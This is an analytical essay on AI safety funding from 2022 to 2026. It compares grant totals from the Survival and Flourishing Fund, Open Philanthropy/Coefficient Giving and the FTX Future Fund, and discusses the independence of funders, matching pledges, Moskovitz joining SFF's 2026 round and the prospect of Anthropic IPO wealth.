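The Future Fund awarded $160 million in its first six months, a pace of more than $300 million a year. SFF's total rose by $14.6 million from 2022 to 2023, or by $24.2 million if Lightspeed is included. Even if the collapse caused the entire increase, SFF replaced only about 5 to 8 per cent of the Future Fund's yearly rate.

That rate may overstate the Future Fund's giving, because the fund did not pay all its awards and might have slowed down. SFF's increase was 15 to 24 per cent of the $100 million that the Future Fund had set as its minimum for the first year. For AI alone, the Future Fund had awarded $20 million in less than four months, a rate of at least $60 million a year. SFF's increase would have covered between a quarter and two-fifths of that annual amount if all of it had gone to AI, but some went to other causes. The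 first round of 2023, for example, recommended $1.16 million for a group working on how to feed people after a global disaster.

In 2024, SFF's total was only $5.9 million above its 2022 level. In 2025 it was $16.9 million above that level, but $9.7 million of the total was matching pledges, which grantees could collect only by raising money elsewhere. From 2023 to 2025, counting Lightspeed and all the matching pledges, SFF committed about $47 million more than it would have at its 2022 rate, which is less than a third of what the Future Fund had awarded in six months.

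## Whether SFF was the main alternative to Open Philanthropy

Even if SFF replaced little of the Future Fund's giving, it could still have become the main alternative to Open Philanthropy, because the other remaining funders might have been smaller. "Main alternative" could mean either that SFF was the second-largest source of money for AI safety or that it supported work Open Philanthropy would not. The evidence that SFF was the second-largest source is good for 2023 but weaker for later years. Its independence from Open Philanthropy became harder to argue for in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also began giving through SFF.

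### How much each funder gave

Adding up the AI safety grants in the funders' public databases gives these estimates:

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73M | $46M |
| FTX Future Fund | $32M | – |
| SFF | $7M | $30M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5M | $4.3M |

(The Future Fund's figure runs from February to August 2022. SFF's figure for 2023 includes Lightspeed.)

The count covers work on the risks of advanced AI and leaves out subjects such as privacy and disinformation. It also omits smaller funds, most individual donors, government research money and the AI companies' own safety teams, so it ranks only a few specialised funders.

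Within those limits, SFF was clearly second in 2023. Even if every dollar from Lightspeed went to AI safety, SFF's own grants came to about $20 million, more than four times the Long-Term Future Fund's. But the Future Fund had given over four times as much as SFF in 2022, so SFF moved up partly because the Future Fund collapsed.

Open Philanthropy's lead over SFF shrank from $66 million to $16 million between the two years, as SFF's giving rose by $23 million and Open Philanthropy's fell by $27 million. The fall may mean little, because Open Philanthropy often makes large multi-year grants, such as $11 million over five years for CHAI in 2021, and the whole amount is counted in the year of the award.

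SFF looks much smaller in later figures. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which Open Philanthropy published shortly before renaming itself Coefficient Giving, put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023. It estimated that this was about 20 times what philanthropists spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, of which SFF's $24 million in 2024 would be 3 to 5 per cent. Unless giving rose extraordinarily fast, this category must be much broader than the one in the table, where three funders gave about $80 million in 2023. SFF could still have been the second-largest funder in 2024, but far behind the largest.

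*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant may cover several years, but it is larger than the total SFF recommended in 2025.

### Whether SFF funded what Open Philanthropy would not

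Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it left some work to others. Most of the money for its grants comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures declines some grants that Open Philanthropy's staff consider outstanding. Coefficient Giving gave the example of grants to conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.

SFF has supported such groups. It lists $777,000 from Tallinn in 2025 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank on technology, and $295,000 from him in 2026 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Moskovitz gave the Foundation for American Innovation $785,000 through SFF in 2026, so he had no fixed objection to funding that group.

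Lightcone Infrastructure is a better example of SFF serving as an alternative to Open Philanthropy. After Open Philanthropy withdrew its support, SFF continued to recommend money for Lightcone, including $661,000 in 2025 and a matching pledge of up to $650,000. Lightcone's campus and discussion site serve much of the field, so one could argue that SFF kept a widely used institution running.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, is a more doubtful example. In 2026 Tallinn gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global and $38,000 to its German branch. A large foundation might avoid funding a protest movement, but that alone does not show that Open Philanthropy had turned PauseAI down, and Moskovitz gave PauseAI Global $480,000 in the same round.

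Many other organisations, however, received money from both funders. SFF gave ARC about $2.2 million in 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave it $1.25 million that November, the same amount as ARC's FTX grant. Redwood received $1.3 million from SFF in 2022, long before the $36 million grant made the news. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, got $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 and $289,000 from SFF in 2025. SFF sometimes gave more than Open Philanthropy. It recommended over $3 million for FAR AI in the first half of 2023, and Open Philanthropy gave it $460,000 that July.

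An organisation can need a second funder even when the first is willing to pay, especially in policy work. A politician may discount a group's advice if nearly all its money comes from one billionaire. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees therefore wanted less than half of their funds to come from any single source. If a group will take no more than half its budget from Good Ventures, every dollar from SFF lets it accept another dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving called this an implicit match. For such a group, SFF is valuable as a complement to Open Philanthropy.

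Open Philanthropy had its own reasons to want other funders in AI safety. It described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and hoped that others would correct its blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to recognize that AI progress was making technical safety research more worthwhile, and in 2025 it was still catching up. It also estimated that it could usually direct outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants, and it was already advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety. Donations made on its advice give grantees more donors but do little to correct the blind spots those donors share with it. SFF is more independent because its Recommenders make their own assessments.

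### SFF's reliance on Tallinn

SFF's critics can fairly say that it replaced one billionaire with another. Tallinn was its only Funder in 2024 and 2025. His published priorities guide the evaluation. Recommenders may support applications outside them, but he makes the final decisions. An organisation rejected by Open Philanthropy could turn to SFF, but SFF would lose most of its money if Tallinn lost his fortune or his interest in funding it.

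SFF's first response is to change its evaluators regularly. None of the three Main Track Recommenders it named in 2024 was among the four it named in 2025. The other tracks changed less, with Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz evaluating for the Freedom Track in both years and Irene Solaiman for the Fairness Track. Some Recommenders stayed anonymous each year, so the true turnover is uncertain.

The tracks also spread the judgement among more people, though Tallinn still provides the money. Since 2024, separate groups of Recommenders have given special weight to freedom and to fairness, so an applicant who fails to impress the main group has another chance. The tracks can direct a lot of money, as the Freedom Track did in 2025.

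Only the matching pledges address that problem directly. According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, they are meant to diversify funding and make grantees more independent. In 2026 SFF offered METR $775,000 and a further $1,426,000 that was very probably a matching pledge. If Tallinn pays two dollars for each dollar METR raises elsewhere, METR must raise $713,000 to collect the full $1,426,000. Matching rewards a charity for finding new donors, though this will be easier for well-known organisations than for new ones.

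Tallinn also offers matching funds outside the grant rounds. Survival and Flourishing Corp is offering a prize for setting up security inspections between leading AI companies. Tallinn has promised $5 million outright and up to $5 million more, at one dollar for every two that other funders give. The prize reaches its maximum of $20 million only if others contribute $10 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

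### Other candidates

The Long-Term Future Fund was neither large nor independent enough to take SFF's place. In 2023 it granted $6.67 million, about two-thirds of it for AI safety, and received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy. It filled a different role by making grants small enough to support a single researcher between jobs. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy.

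Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund have a better claim to independence. Both run funds and advise donors, and Coefficient Giving described them as working independently of it. Coefficient Giving was particularly glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for technical safety research before Open Philanthropy expanded its own funding for such work. A donor who distrusts both Moskovitz's and Tallinn's judgement might prefer either of them. But neither publishes its evaluations in a yearly round as SFF does, so it is hard for outsiders to compare their influence.

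The Future of Life Institute, which received $665 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, was the strongest candidate by wealth. It was a Funder in SFF's 2023 rounds, so the two were partners for a time as well as possible rivals.

Newer funders have appeared since. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation, working with Macroscopic Ventures, invited proposals on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer. The call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. It covered a single topic and was roughly a sixth the size of SFF's main round that year.

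### The 2026 round and Moskovitz

When the 2026 round opened, the Survival and Flourishing Fund named Tallinn as its Funder. It expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in the Main Round, which included the Freedom and Fairness tracks. Moskovitz later joined as a second Funder, and the final total was $63.64 million.

| Recipient | Tallinn, grant | Tallinn, probable matching pledge | Moskovitz |
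|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
| Effective Institutions Project | $133,000 | $336,000 | $1,723,000 |
| AI Alignment Foundation | $29,000 | $277,000 | $1,541,000 |
| Palisade Research | $482,000 | – | $1,360,000 |
| Atlas Computing | $2,049,000 | – | $727,000 |
| PauseAI Global | $1,017,000 | – | $480,000 |
| Oath Technologies | $2,732,000 | – | $243,000 |
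| METR | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | – |
| AI Futures Project | $1,305,000 | – | – |
| All 115 entries | $25.1M | $9.0M | $29.0M |

(The bottom row adds up SFF's list, which comes to about $0.5 million less than the announced total.)

Moskovitz supplied 46 per cent of the listed money. Tallinn's $34.1 million was almost the same as SFF's total for 2025, so the round's growth came from the new Funder. Tallinn's contribution alone would still have exceeded the top of the estimate by about $6 million. Some of the money was for work other than AI, as the two men gave $2.1 million to two groups working on longer lifespans and $1.6 million to two working on biosecurity.

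Lightcone had been the best illustration of SFF's independence from Open Philanthropy, but 82 per cent of what it was offered in this round came from Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's chief donor. His $3,011,000 was more than twice what SFF had offered Lightcone in 2025.

SFF was still a partial alternative, because its Recommenders, not Coefficient Giving's staff, evaluated these applications. Moskovitz evidently found their advice worth following on a grant that Coefficient Giving, his usual adviser, had stopped making. Applicants could now seek his money through either group of evaluators. This helps those whom Coefficient Giving has rejected, but not groups that need to show they are free of Moskovitz's money.

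Such a group could still find support from Tallinn. He was the only donor for 45 of the 115 entries, worth $15 million including the probable matching pledges, while Moskovitz was never the only donor. Moskovitz's absence from those 45 entries doesn't show that he disliked the projects. They include the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded generously, and he may have seen no need to support the same organisation twice.

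It is also uncertain whether his $29 million was new money for the field. If he would otherwise have given it through Coefficient Giving, the round moved money from one set of evaluators to another. Tallinn, at least, did not respond to a second Funder by cutting his own giving through the round.

### Money from Anthropic and Lightcone Commons

Both funders may soon look small next to donations tied to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. It has pledged 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at that price, to a public benefit fund, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that about half of Anthropic's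 employees take part in donation matching, and that a scheme for early employees added three dollars for each dollar they gave.

Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan noted that this was a model's projection, not a commitment. If 1 per cent of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $400 million a year, more than six times SFF's 2026 Main Round. No one knows how much will go there. Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company and has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the new fund.

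This money would make grantees less dependent on Tallinn and Moskovitz but more dependent on the AI industry. A group might hesitate to criticise Anthropic if its donors' wealth consists of Anthropic shares. Chen (2026) raised a financial risk in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asking what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. He suspected that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depended heavily on AI. If he is right, a crash would hit the old and new donors together, so having more donors would offer little protection. One commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.

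More donors also make it harder to agree on who pays for what. If several donors would each support the same charity, each has a reason to wait for the others and save money for causes that only they care about. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform run by Lightcone Infrastructure, tries to solve this by dividing the cost in proportion to each donor's giving in the round. If one donor is giving $2 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $300,000 project, the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000. Donors can see the applications and simulate the results before committing anything, and can leave at any time. They pay a fee of 5 per cent of their grants, and two-fifths of that fee goes to evaluators.

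The platform grew out of the software behind SFF and Lightspeed, but it is open to a wider range of applicants than SFF. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* invites individuals, companies and charities to apply, and offers to act as fiscal sponsor for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable. Evaluators can also recommend organisations that have not applied. The Epistemics Fund is sponsored by Ought, a former grantee of both the Future Fund and SFF, and its applicants also enter the platform's general round. Lightcone Commons has completed its first round. If it attracts many of the new donors, it could use the S-Process's methods without relying on Tallinn for funding, which SFF has been unable to do for most of its history.
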